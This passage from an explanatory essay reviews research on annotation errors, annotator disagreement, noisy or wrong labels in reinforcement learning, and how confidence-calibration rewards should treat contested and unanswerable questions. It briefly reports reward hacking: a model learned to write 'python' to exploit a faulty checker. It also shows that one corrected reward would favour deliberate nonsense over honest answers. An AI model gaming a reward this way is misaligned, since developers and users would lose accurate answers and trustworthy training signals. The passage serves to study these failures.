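A stricter rule, which keeps a reason only if at least two of the other three annotators accept it, raised agreement to 0.69 and left 1.28 labels per item. It's hard to say whether this rule removed more errors or more legitimate minority readings. The difference was largest for the answer "neither". Writers or their peers rejected 153 of the reasons for it, and the writer still stood by 92 of those. For contested questions, the writer's own verdict is the safer test, because a peer vote can remove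 the dissenter's label on claim B, while the writer's own recheck usually won't. However, a mistake that the writer keeps defending will remain until the expert step.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested ways to find the 129 errors with less effort. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision measures how near the top the errors came, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

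| Method of ranking | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| How slowly a small model learns the label (Datamaps) | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4's judgment of the reasons | 31.3% | 46 |
| Fewest votes among 100 crowd-workers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Fewest votes among the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 |
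| Fewest votes among the four, with ties broken by Datamaps | 50.4% | not reported |

Of the 100 labels with the least support among crowd-workers, 65 were not errors, and at least 54 of those were valid labels on items that had more than one valid label. Deleting all 100 would therefore have removed more legitimate variation than error. Judgments from three trained peers were also better than the votes of 100 crowd-workers for identifying errors, which suggests paying for trained annotators before paying for more annotators.

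This experiment gives stronger support for using the procedure on ambiguous items than on contested ones. People who disagreed about a premise on newspaper prices were mostly reading the sentence differently, and nobody in the experiment had to judge the reasons of a moral or political opponent.

### Patterns across annotators, and models as annotators

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data to test whether the annotators were aiming at one shared answer. If they were, most of the variation should come from the items, because hard items confuse everyone. If the annotators have different but stable standards, most of it should come from the annotators and from particular pairs of them.

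The result depended on the definition of an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, items varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale. When it meant an annotator rejecting their own reason, annotators varied far more than items (1.19 against 0.05). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure from consensus, but lower odds of an annotator rejecting their own reason. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotation patterns to identify ambiguous items.

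In a third analysis, of who approved whose reasons, they found that some pairs of annotators approved each other's reasons more than their general strictness would predict. They conclude that the data fit several individual truths better than one shared truth. The evidence is fairly weak, because items still accounted for nearly as much variation as the judges' strictness did, and four annotators give only sixteen pairings, four of which are people judging themselves. Chew and colleagues also point out that two annotators may agree because they share a bad shortcut, or because both are experts and the others are not. A developer can use the pattern to decide where to look for a dispute, but still needs to read the reasons.

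Collecting reasons takes annotators a long time. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, so the four of them together spent about 20 minutes per item. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) instead had four open language models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, write reasons for the labels in the first round and score them in the second.

The models wrote a justification for nearly every possible label on every item, so a model-written reason is not evidence that any informed person holds the view. Scoring the reasons helped somewhat. The best setup, which used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, reached an average precision of 26.8% at finding the errors that human annotators had flagged, while the small models did about as well as random ordering.

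Zuo and colleagues also removed suspected errors from the human labels and trained two small models to predict what share of 100 crowd-workers chose each label. Removing the labels that humans had flagged made the predicted shares worse. Removing the labels that language models had flagged improved the choice of labels in all 24 combinations they tried, but brought the predicted shares closer to the crowd's in only one. The shares matter more for training confidence. But the crowd-workers also made mistakes, so a model trained on cleaner labels could move away from the crowd's shares because it avoids those mistakes.

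### Whether training tolerates wrong labels

Developers could skip this work if reinforcement learning worked despite wrong labels, and some results suggested that it did. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, and tested it on the 500 maths problems in MATH-500. Training with true labels raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. An earlier version of the abstract also reported a gain of 24.1 points from incorrect labels.

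Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute this because many of the "incorrect" labels were correct. Shao and colleagues had built the labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that didn't match the answer key. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 at random and found 8 were correct. Sometimes the problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one, and sometimes the checker didn't recognise the same answer in a different format.

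The researchers then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a program compared the supposedly wrong labels with those lists. Where the formats differed, GPT-5 judged whether the answers were equivalent. The researchers read samples of 100 of GPT-5's verdicts and revised its instructions until a fresh sample contained no errors, which puts its error rate below about 3%. The check removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

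Training on those gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct labels. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME, a harder American competition, and 8.5 on its easier counterpart, AMC. The average gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. The model also wrote shorter solutions. With one attempt per problem it still did better than before training, but with several attempts it solved fewer problems than before.

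Zhu and Kang, like Shao and colleagues, found that training on wrong labels improves single-attempt accuracy over the untrained model. But they argue that the labels themselves taught the model nothing useful, because rewarding it for putting its final answer in a box produced at least as large a gain. The two groups also tested randomness differently. Shao and colleagues gave out rewards at random, whatever the model answered. Zhu and Kang instead replaced the answer key with random labels, such as a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.

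Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a step in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can move the model and can strengthen habits the model already has. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test problems before. Its evidence includes a completion test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that is not among the model's listed sources, and says that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Whichever explanation is right, a gain by this one model on an old benchmark is poor evidence that labels don't matter.

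### Real annotation errors, and what they would do to confidence

Zhu and Kang also worked with mistakes people had made. They drew 600 training items from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into SQL database queries, in which each question has a reference query written by a person. One researcher proposed a correction where the query was wrong, a second checked it, and a third stepped in the two times they disagreed. They corrected 372 of the 600 items, or 62%.

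They trained five open models, from 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version and tested them on a separate set with corrected answers. The models trained on the original items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate, so correcting a few hundred labels by hand was well worth the effort, at least for a dataset with this many errors.

These results all measure accuracy, and Zhu and Kang did not have the models state a confidence. But the formula for the best confidence under label noise can be used to predict what a confidence reward would have trained them to state. If each of the 372 faulty queries returned a different result from the right one, a correct query would match the original labels only 38% of the time. A model that was certain of its SQL but couldn't tell which items had faulty labels would then score best by stating a confidence of 0.38.

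The wrong maths labels would instead raise the model's confidence. They were the model's own typical mistakes, so it matched them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher on these labels than on correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. With a confidence reward added, the model would score best by stating high confidence in those mistakes.

The programs that mark answers also make errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. In one comparison on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A confidence reward that used the rule-based checker would teach a model to state about 0.90 confidence when it is certain an answer is right. With the language model checker, the best confidence to state would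 be 0.84 for an answer certain to be right and 0.34 for one certain to be wrong.

Gupta and Joshi mainly found that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions at random lowered final accuracy only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model learned to write "python". Studies that found an imperfect checker good enough mostly tested random flips, while Zhu and Kang tested wrong answers that the model already favoured. Random flips can also be harmful, and a flip rate of 30% made a Llama model's training collapse.

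### Correcting for slips without finding them

If slips are random and their rates are known, a developer can cancel them on average without knowing which labels are wrong. Write a for the recorded label (1 for "true", 0 for "false"), and keep e0 and e1 for the slip rates on false and true claims. The correction replaces a with

(a − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

The correction changes the average label of a true claim from 1 − e1 to 1, and that of a false claim from e0 to 0. The formula inverts the relation that Gupta and Joshi give between the reward a developer intends and the reward a faulty checker returns.

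With both slip rates at 0.1, a "true" label becomes 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and a "false" label becomes −0.1/0.8 = −0.125. These values are no longer possible outcomes, but the average Brier penalty is still lowest when the stated confidence equals the average label. For claim A, that average is 0.1 × 1.125 + 0.9 × (−0.125) = 0, so the correction moves the best confidence from 0.1 to the correct value of 0.

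The correction does the same to claim B, where one label in ten is "true", but here it erases a qualified dissenter's view. Claims C and D also go to 0, although their labels contained no slips and 0.1 was the right answer. In larger disputes, the correction exaggerates the majority, turning a 60% share into 62.5%. Any minority of 10% or less drops to zero.

The harm to claim B comes from using the wrong slip rate. In the earlier case, its annotators also click the wrong button 5% of the time, so 14% of the labels are "true". Correcting with both slip rates set to 0.05 gives (0.14 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.1, which is the share of annotators who endorse the claim. The correction preserves real disagreement if the rates measure only slips. Developers can estimate the rates by including items with settled answers, or from labels that annotators withdraw on a second look. If they estimate the rates from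 disagreement instead, the correction will remove real disagreement as if it were error.

### Two technical traps

The first trap affects models that choose their own answers. Replacing the match m in RLCR's reward, m − (q − m)², with the corrected value leaves the best confidence q unchanged but can change which answer gets the highest average reward. Suppose a checker rejects 30% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, so a match counts as 1/0.7 = 1.43. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given at an honest confidence of 0.3, gets an average reward of about −0.04. Deliberate nonsense at confidence 0 gets 0, which is more than the average for any honest answer with less than a 43% chance of being right.

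The extra penalty comes from squaring the corrected value. Because m is always 0 or 1, the original reward equals 2mq − q², which has no m² term. Substituting the corrected value for m in this form restores the original incentives on average.

The logarithmic score has a different problem. With a corrected label of 1.125, the penalty falls without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1, so a model that has memorised that label can keep improving its score by moving closer to certainty.

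### Where corrections fail

Corrections work only if slip rates are the same for all items. In the earlier example, annotators accept 30% of false medical claims but make no mistakes in geography. If a dataset contains equally many false claims of each kind, the average e0 is 0.15. Correcting all labels at that rate lowers the best confidence for a false medical claim from 0.3 to 0.18, which is still too high. For a geographical claim with a 20% chance of being true, it lowers the best confidence from 0.2, which was correct, to 0.06.

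In practice, error rates differ between labels. In VariErr, annotators withdrew 18% of their reasons for "false", 16% of those for "true" and 6% of those for "neither". Error rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

Correcting rewards for label errors doesn't help on a question whose answer key is wrong, even if the estimated error rates are accurate, because the checker marks every attempt against the same wrong answer. GRPO, the usual training algorithm, compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same question. The correction shifts and scales all those rewards equally, so attempts that match the wrong answer still score higher. Such a correction works only by averaging over many questions that the model can't tell apart.

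Low-quality labels are also the hardest to correct. When both slip rates are 0.4, the correction changes the two labels to 3 and −2. The corrected labels are right on average, but their variance is 25 times that of the uncorrected labels.

Cai and colleagues developed two corrections for this kind of training in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). The first uses both error rates, like the formula above. The second uses only the rate at which the checker rejects right answers, which a developer can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejections to another checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, the second correction raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the checker's errors depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gains were between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

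Zhu and Kang tested the same version on their wrong maths labels and gave it the true error rate, which a developer would not normally know. With half of the labels wrong, it did not consistently beat ordinary training. On the original BIRD items, models trained with it were still 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on the corrected items, and one did significantly worse than with no correction.

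Of the remedies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only rechecking the labels worked for wrong answer keys. Not every label needs rechecking, and rejected answers are a good place to start. In an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were right. One system has a small language model recheck only the rejected answers. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and training time by 6%, but the system's developers did not report how often the small model accepted a wrong answer.

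## Choosing a training label for a contested question

Rechecking labels removes most careless errors, and rewriting a question can separate its possible meanings. On some questions, though, qualified annotators understand one another's reasons and still disagree. Suppose 30% of them endorse the claim that it is wrong to kill animals for food when other food is available, and 70% reject it. A confidence reward scores the model's stated confidence against a label. The developer can use the majority's verdict as the label, the verdict of one annotator chosen at random, or the 30% endorsement rate, or can leave the claim out.

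| Choice | What it costs | What the model's number means for this claim | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Several verdicts per item | About 0: a large panel would vote the claim down | A written standard settles the question |
| Sampled label | One verdict per item, from a randomly chosen annotator | 0.3: the chance that another annotator from the same pool says "true" | There are many items and little money |
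| Soft label | Several verdicts per item, all kept | 0.3, with the same meaning | The developer already has the verdicts, or will train on the items repeatedly |
| Removal | Several verdicts to find the dispute, and the loss of the item | Nothing in particular, since no training label stands behind it | The annotators are few or unrepresentative, or users will read the number as the chance of truth |

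### Majority labels and written standards

A user who sees a confidence of 0 for the claim about animals will think the claim is plainly false, but the number is only a prediction of how a vote would go. For most contested questions, this is enough reason to avoid majority labels.

They do suit questions that a written standard settles. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) draw on a distinction between annotation that describes people's various beliefs and annotation that prescribes one consistent belief. If a company's rules define an insult, the question has one correct answer for moderators who apply those rules, whatever they privately find insulting. A moderator who disagrees with the majority has probably misread the rules. The model's number then means the chance that a comment breaks the rules, and the developer should describe it that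 way.

Aroyo and Welty (2015) also object in *Truth Is a Lie* that detailed guidelines raise agreement without raising quality, because they push annotators into choices they may not think are valid. One set of guidelines, which took more than a year to write, told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos in the capital counted as placing her in the capital.

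### Sampled and soft labels teach the same number

Write s for the share of the whole annotator pool that would call a claim true. If n randomly chosen annotators judge it, and the reward compares the model's confidence q with the share of those n who say "true", the average Brier penalty is

(q − s)² + s(1 − s)/n

The best confidence is therefore s for any number of annotators n, including a sampled label, where n is 1. Adding annotators makes the label less noisy but doesn't change the confidence the model is trained to state.

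Noise matters more when someone wants to know the share for one particular claim. If the true share is 30%, the standard deviation of the measured share is about 19 percentage points with six annotators, 10 with twenty and 5 with a hundred. Aroyo and Welty asked crowd-workers which medical relation a sentence expressed, and found that the distribution of answers stabilized at 15 to 20 workers per sentence. A developer who only needs the noise to cancel over thousands of items can use far fewer annotators per item.

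The price difference between a soft label and a single verdict is also smaller than it looks. A developer learns that a claim is contested by paying several people to judge it and give reasons, and those same judgments supply the soft label at no extra cost. Collecting one verdict per item is cheaper only if the developer skips this check. The soft label should count only the verdicts that annotators still stand by after rechecking.

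Soft labels have a further advantage in reinforcement learning. RLCR marks every attempt at a question against the same label, so if that label is a single verdict from the minority, training pushes every attempt toward the minority's answer. A model that memorises the verdict learns the wrong share for that question, which a soft label of, say, 0.3 would have taught it correctly.

To use a soft label in RLCR, the developer replaces the match m with the share for the model's answer. Suppose the shares for "Is it wrong to kill animals for food when other food is available?" are 0.7 for "no" and 0.3 for "yes". Answering "no" at confidence 0.7 then gets a reward of 0.7, and answering "yes" at confidence 0.3 gets 0.3. With sampled labels, the average rewards are 0.49 and 0.09. The gap is 0.4 in both cases, so the model still gets the most reward by giving the more popular answer. "People disagree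 about this" still gets no reward unless the developer adds a separate "disputed" verdict.

### What removal costs

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, warns that dropping items with low agreement wastes data, and cites work in which models trained only on high-agreement items performed worse. Dropping them creates another problem in confidence training, because users will still ask contested questions. A model trained only on settled claims learns to express its own ignorance as a number, but that training does not determine what confidence it will state for a claim that it fully understands and people dispute.

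Even so, an arbitrary number may do less harm than a precise one that users misread. If the verdicts come from four graduate students, or if the product presents every number as the chance that a claim is true, it is better to remove contested questions from the confidence reward. They can still be used to teach the model to explain both sides.

### An experiment with majority and sampled labels

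Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compared these labels on classifiers, models that assign a probability to each of a few fixed categories. They adjusted only the probabilities, without retraining the classifiers. The simplest adjustment, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

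The first experiment used a toy dataset of points in three clusters. Annotators all agree about the outer two, but in the middle cluster 70% choose one category and 30% choose another, so the majority label is always the same. The researchers trained a small network on majority labels and fitted the temperature to majority labels too. Measured against those labels, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11%, so a developer who ran only that test would have recorded an improvement. Measured against labels drawn at random in proportion to the annotators' votes, it raised the error from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident, and most of the remaining error was in the disputed cluster.

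Tao and colleagues then used four real datasets, with two classifiers for each. CIFAR-10H contains small, blurry photographs with about 51 human labels each, and ChaosNLI is the crowd-labelled set of sentence pairs from which VariErr drew its items. The other two, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, contain pictures of skin lesions. The table gives the calibration error, measured against randomly drawn annotator labels, for one classifier per dataset.

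| Items | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to one sampled label per item | Temperature fitted to the annotator shares | More flexible method fitted to the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.29% | 1.45% | 1.51% | 1.25% |
| ChaosNLI | 10.55% | 2.82% | 3.22% | 2.57% |
| ISIC 2019 | 18.72% | 10.09% | 9.76% | 8.35% |
| DermaMNIST | 22.25% | 5.07% | 5.13% | 3.94% |

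Across all eight classifiers, the flexible method cut the error by 55% to 87% compared with a temperature fitted to majority labels. The same method fitted to majority labels was usually slightly worse than the plain temperature, so the improvement came from the labels. For temperature scaling, one sampled label per item worked about as well as the full shares, with differences of at most 0.6 percentage points.

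The skin results deserve less weight. No public dataset gave several doctors' readings of these images, so the researchers simulated annotators from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. Every image with the same consensus diagnosis therefore got the same spread of opinion, regardless of how typical the lesion looked. On the two datasets with human labels, the reduction was 71% to 84%.

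They also tried a method that needs no annotator shares. It takes the classifier's average doubt about the majority label and spreads that amount of probability over all the categories. This reduced the error from 10.55% to 4.16% on ChaosNLI, but only from 17.04% to 15.49% for one of the skin classifiers. The method uses the model's doubt as a stand-in for human disagreement, but the two can differ. A model can be unsure where an obscure person was born even though people don't disagree about it, and can have little doubt about a familiar moral question that people do dispute.

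### How far the result carries over to confidence rewards

The researchers studied classifiers and adjusted them after training, whereas RLCR changes the model itself during training. Their result therefore provides little direct evidence about language models trained with a confidence reward.

The finding about majority labels should also hold for language models, because it follows from the scoring rule. The finding that one sampled label is enough is less certain to hold. Temperature scaling estimates a single number from thousands of items (5,000 photographs for CIFAR-10H), so noise in individual labels has almost no effect. Unlike a language model, it also can't memorise individual labels. Sampled labels may still work well in a single pass over a large dataset, but a developer who plans to make several passes over a small one should pay for soft labels.

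### Labels from people and labels from models

Soft labels can come from a model instead of from people. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, tested this on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, in which a program blends two digits into one image and a model supplies the label probabilities. The researchers recruited 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, with an average of six people per image.

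The human majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and about 33% of the blended ones. People disagreed with each other on 81% of the blended images. So the model-made labels were a poor guide to what people saw in many of the blended images.

Earlier studies found that soft labels improve accuracy, but collecting more labels also corrects some wrong ones, and those studies did not separate the two effects. Pavlovic and colleagues separated them by training small networks on either the original labels, the new human majority labels or the new human soft labels. On blended images that people agreed about, switching to the new majority label raised accuracy by 9.0 to 14.8 percentage points. On images that people split over, the gain was only 0.7 to 4.4 points, since there was often no clear majority. Soft labels added another 4.0 to 7.1 points to that gain.

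The effect on confidence was larger. For blended images that divided people, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human shares and the predictions of one network, LeNet, was 1.61 after training on model-made labels, 0.91 with human majority labels and 0.48 with human soft labels. Six labels per image were enough to produce this effect, whereas an influential earlier dataset had used about 50.

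Which training labels look best depends on where the test labels come from. The networks trained on model-made labels got 77% to 88% of the divisive images right when scored against the original model-made labels, while those trained on human labels got 48% to 59%. When the test used the human majority label instead, the networks trained on model-made labels dropped to between 54% and 56%, below those trained on human labels. A developer who uses the same model to make both the training and test labels won't see this drop.

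Pavlovic and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to language, and they tested only one way of making synthetic labels. The evidence on language models as annotators is mixed. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that earlier studies found a partial match with human disagreement, but also differences specific to each model. Replacing human label shares with model-generated ones is therefore risky on contested questions, where a model can easily describe a spread of opinion that no group of people holds.

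### What a split is evidence of

Researchers who agree that majority labels lose information disagree about what that information is. Tao and colleagues call disagreement among annotators irreducible aleatoric uncertainty, inherent to the task, because competent people can legitimately reach different verdicts about the same input. Dermatologists, for example, may disagree about whether a lesion is malignant.

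The example is awkward because a lesion is either malignant or not, and a biopsy can usually show which. Tao and colleagues could reply that the doubt is irreducible for anyone who has only the photograph. That is fair, but a patient wants to know how often lesions that look like this turn out to be malignant, and the share of dermatologists who would say "malignant" can be higher or lower than that rate. Calling the doubt about the claim about animals "irreducible" is questionable for a different reason, since people do change their minds on hearing an argument.

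Plank treats a split as information about the items and the people who judged them. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Two readers can both be right about what an indirect reply means, or about how a comment comes across to them. She accepts that some questions, such as the capital of Italy, have a single true answer. She asks dataset builders to publish each annotator's labels along with information about the annotators. This advice applies to contested questions too, though part of her argument doesn't, because killing animals for food can't be both wrong and not wrong in the same circumstances. She concedes that telling errors from real variation remains hard, and that evidence for learning directly from individual labels was scarce, with better results for images than for text.

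Aroyo and Welty go further, arguing that disagreement is "not noise but signal" because it can reveal an ambiguous sentence, a vague category or a careless worker. They also argue that truth outside mathematics is relative and most closely related to consensus. They therefore compute a score from the crowd's answers and treat it as the probability that a sentence expresses a given relation.

This is plausible for the questions they studied. What a sentence expresses depends largely on how readers understand it, so the readers' verdicts are close to being the correct answer. It is much less plausible for whether a drug works, and one of their own examples shows the difference. A sentence says that a physician identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease that accompanies it. Medical experts marked it as stating that one causes the other, because they knew that to be true.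 Crowd-workers didn't, because the sentence doesn't state it, so their label was the better guide to what the sentence says, although the experts' label was the better guide to the disease.

More recent work also treats disagreement as informative. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, call the single "ground truth" a fallacy that treats disagreement as technical noise. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that wherever uncertainty is genuine, the share of annotators who chose each label is the correct target, not an approximation to one. It notes that experts also disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and that annotators' demographics affect their judgments of politeness. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) likewise distinguishes its setting from learning with noisy labels, because the annotator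 distribution is itself the target. These are good reasons not to treat the minority as mistaken, but they don't establish whether people who use a confidence number want it to represent a share of annotators.

### Whether calibration makes sense when people disagree

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) objects that the usual definition of calibration assumes every answer is either right or wrong. Its example is an oracle whose confidence in each label equals the exact share of people who chose it. The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is lower because people are split. The usual test therefore rates it as badly underconfident. On ChaosNLI items, the oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than an ordinary classifier's 0.14. To pass the test, it would have to report shares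 that differ from the true ones.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities, item by item, with the share of human annotators who chose each label. Temperature scaling cut the classifier's usual calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, which is near-perfect by that measure. But its average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items than before had a distance close to zero.

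Tao and colleagues accept the criticism of majority labels but still use calibration error, which they measure against randomly drawn annotator labels. They argue that this captures the overconfidence experienced by a user who sees one annotator's verdict at a time. The oracle does pass their version, because an answer that 70% of people give matches a random person's answer 70% of the time.

Tao and colleagues' version of calibration error can still miss errors that cancel out. Suppose half the claims in a test have 50% support, the rest have 90%, and a model outputs a confidence of 0.7 for every claim. Its answers match 70% of the drawn labels, so its calibration error is zero, although its confidence is off by 20 points on every claim. Tao and colleagues add the Brier and logarithmic scores partly for this reason. A developer who wants the model's confidence to reflect how much support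 each claim has needs to compare the two item by item, with enough annotators per item to make the comparison reliable.

Baan and colleagues (2024) argue that a model's predicted probability is ambiguous, because researchers sometimes read it as the chance that the model is right and sometimes as the share of people who would choose a label. They recommend using the predicted distribution to describe people's views and a separate mechanism to estimate the model's own errors.

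### From "30% of annotators say so" to "30% likely to be true"

Users will tend to read a confidence of 0.3 as a 30% chance that the claim is true. But when 30% of annotators call a claim true, the probability that it is true can be far from 30%, even if the annotators are honest and fairly good. Suppose half of the claims in a dataset are true, and each of ten annotators independently judges 70% of claims correctly. If three call a claim true and seven call it false, the odds in its favour are (3/7)⁴, or about 1 to 30, which is a probability of roughly 3%. If 30 out of a hundred such annotators call it true, it is almost certainly false.

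A shared misconception can also make annotators' support for a claim much lower than the probability that it is true. If 70% of a panel believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the claim that Canberra is the capital gets only 30% support, although it is certainly true. Pavlovic and colleagues mention a similar case in handwriting, where someone means to write a 7 and most observers see a 1. Referring questions that divide annotators to experts catches popular misconceptions, but experts can be wrong together, as most geologists were in the 1930s when they rejected continental drift.

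The share also depends on whom the developer recruits. Suppose 10% of one group endorses a claim and 90% of another does. A pool drawn three-quarters from the first group gives a share of 30%, and an evenly mixed pool gives 50%, though the evidence for the claim is the same. Baan and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that one population's shares are not universally correct and that a single figure may not represent any group within the population, just as 30% describes neither group here. Reweighting the pool to match a national population would give a better estimate of national opinion, but not of whether the claim is true.

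It isn't clear what a probability of truth would mean for a moral question. A label of 0.3 might record that 30% of people think killing animals for food is wrong. If there is no fact about whether it is wrong, 0.3 cannot be the probability that the claim is true. If there is such a fact, the number of supporters is weak evidence for it, and those supporters would not accept that being outnumbered makes their claim 70% likely to be false. Aroyo and Welty tie truth to consensus, so they could define the probability of truth as the share of people who agree, but then a majority could never be wrong about a moral question while it remained a majority.

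The best defence of the share is that a model that states 0.3 may be giving a good forecast of what a randomly chosen annotator will say. The number is useful to anyone who wants to know how divided people are, but it needs an accurate description, such as "about 30% of the reviewers we recruited in 2026 would call this claim true". The description includes a date because opinions change. In Aroyo and Welty's example, annotators in the 1990s would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero and those after 2001 a terrorist. Tao and colleagues call a randomly drawn annotator's verdict the "true label", which invites readers to mistake a forecast of opinion for the probability that the claim is true.

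It is harder to describe the model's confidence carefully when the training data also contains settled claims. For a settled claim, a forecast of the annotators' verdict is also the chance that the claim is true. "The chance that one of our reviewers would say 'true'" is accurate for both settled and contested claims, but a user can't tell from it which kind of claim the number describes. Unless the model can report the kind of claim separately, a developer whose users mainly want facts should keep contested claims out of the confidence reward.

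## What to do with questions that have no resolvable answer

A developer can count the verdicts on a contested claim, but other questions have no verdict to record, perhaps because the prompt omits a fact or the evidence no longer exists. A confidence reward still requires a label for every question in the training set, so the developer has to rewrite these questions, choose labels for them or leave them out.

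### Six cases

Developers can rewrite most of these questions so they have an answer. The questions about the dog and the leopards are examples from *AbstentionBench* by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), which introduces a large set of test questions.

| Case | Example | A version with an answer | If the question stays as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" | Add the dog's weight | Accept "I need her weight" as correct |
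| False presupposition | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" | "Do any leopards have wings?" | Accept a correction of the premise |
| Undecided future event | "Will it rain in Oslo on 1 March next year?" | The same question, labelled on 2 March | Leave it out until then |
| Annulled forecast | "Will the home team win the final?", when the organisers cancel the match | "Will the team win, fail to win or not play?" | Drop it, and say that the number assumes the match takes place |
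| Lost evidence | "What did Cleopatra eat on the morning of her tenth birthday?" | "Does any surviving source record it?" | Accept "nobody can find out" as correct |
| No fact of the matter | "Is this man bald?", about a borderline case | "What share of English speakers would call him bald?" | Keep it out of the confidence reward |

Someone who has only the prompt can't answer the question about the dog because its weight is missing, but the owner can weigh the dog. The question about Cleopatra's breakfast has an answer, but nobody can find it out. The question about baldness may have no answer.

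Training a model on a rewritten question, such as whether any source records Cleopatra's breakfast, doesn't teach it how likely she was to have eaten figs. To train the model to estimate that kind of likelihood, a developer could ask about people whose diaries record their breakfasts, and hide the diaries from the model. The resulting confidence would apply to Cleopatra only to the extent that their breakfasts resembled hers.

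### HotpotQA-Modified: keeping a label that the text does not support

The training set that Damani and colleagues used for RLCR contains many questions with missing information. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, including the two needed to answer it. For their version, HotpotQA-Modified, they removed both of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions, one from another third and none from the rest. They left eight paragraphs with every question and kept the original answer as the label.

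One question asks for the nationality of Jacques Sernas, an actor in the film *Fugitive in Trieste*. The label is "Lithuanian-born French", but the eight paragraphs mention only other productions he appeared in. The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4 and wrote in its analysis that the text did not give his nationality. Exact matching counts "French" as wrong, so in training this answer would get a reward of −0.16. "The paragraphs do not say", at a confidence of 0.95, would describe the text better but get about −0.90.

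The confidence of 0.4 is the estimated chance that "French" will match a hidden answer. It depends on both whether Sernas was French and whether the answer key uses that word. The user can't tell from it that the paragraphs leave the question open.

Such forecasts succeed fairly often. The RLCR model was right on 62.1% of questions with both paragraphs present, and on 44.4% of a test set built like the training set. If that test set was also split equally among questions with both paragraphs, one paragraph and neither, the model matched the label on about 36% of questions with one or both missing, presumably by remembering the answer or guessing well. Its average confidence on those questions should therefore be about 0.36, not 0.

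The model's stated confidence was a good forecast of whether its answers were right. Its calibration error on the modified questions was 0.08, compared with 0.54 for the copy trained only for correctness. Right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 80% of the time, compared with 69% on the intact questions, perhaps because a missing paragraph is a warning sign that is easy to spot.

This is useful to someone who wants to know where Sernas came from, but not to someone who wants to know what a document says. If a contract has no notice clause and a model trained this way is asked for the notice period, its best response is to give the most common period, say 30 days, with moderate confidence.

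The developer can fix this by adding a second label that records whether the text settles the question. This takes little work, because whoever removed the paragraphs knows which questions lack them. Someone should check the items that lost only one paragraph, since the remaining text may sometimes be enough to settle the question.

### Dropping unanswerable questions is not neutral

If a developer drops all unresolvable questions from training, the model has to extrapolate from questions that have answers. Experiments with plain correctness rewards suggest that it will extrapolate badly.

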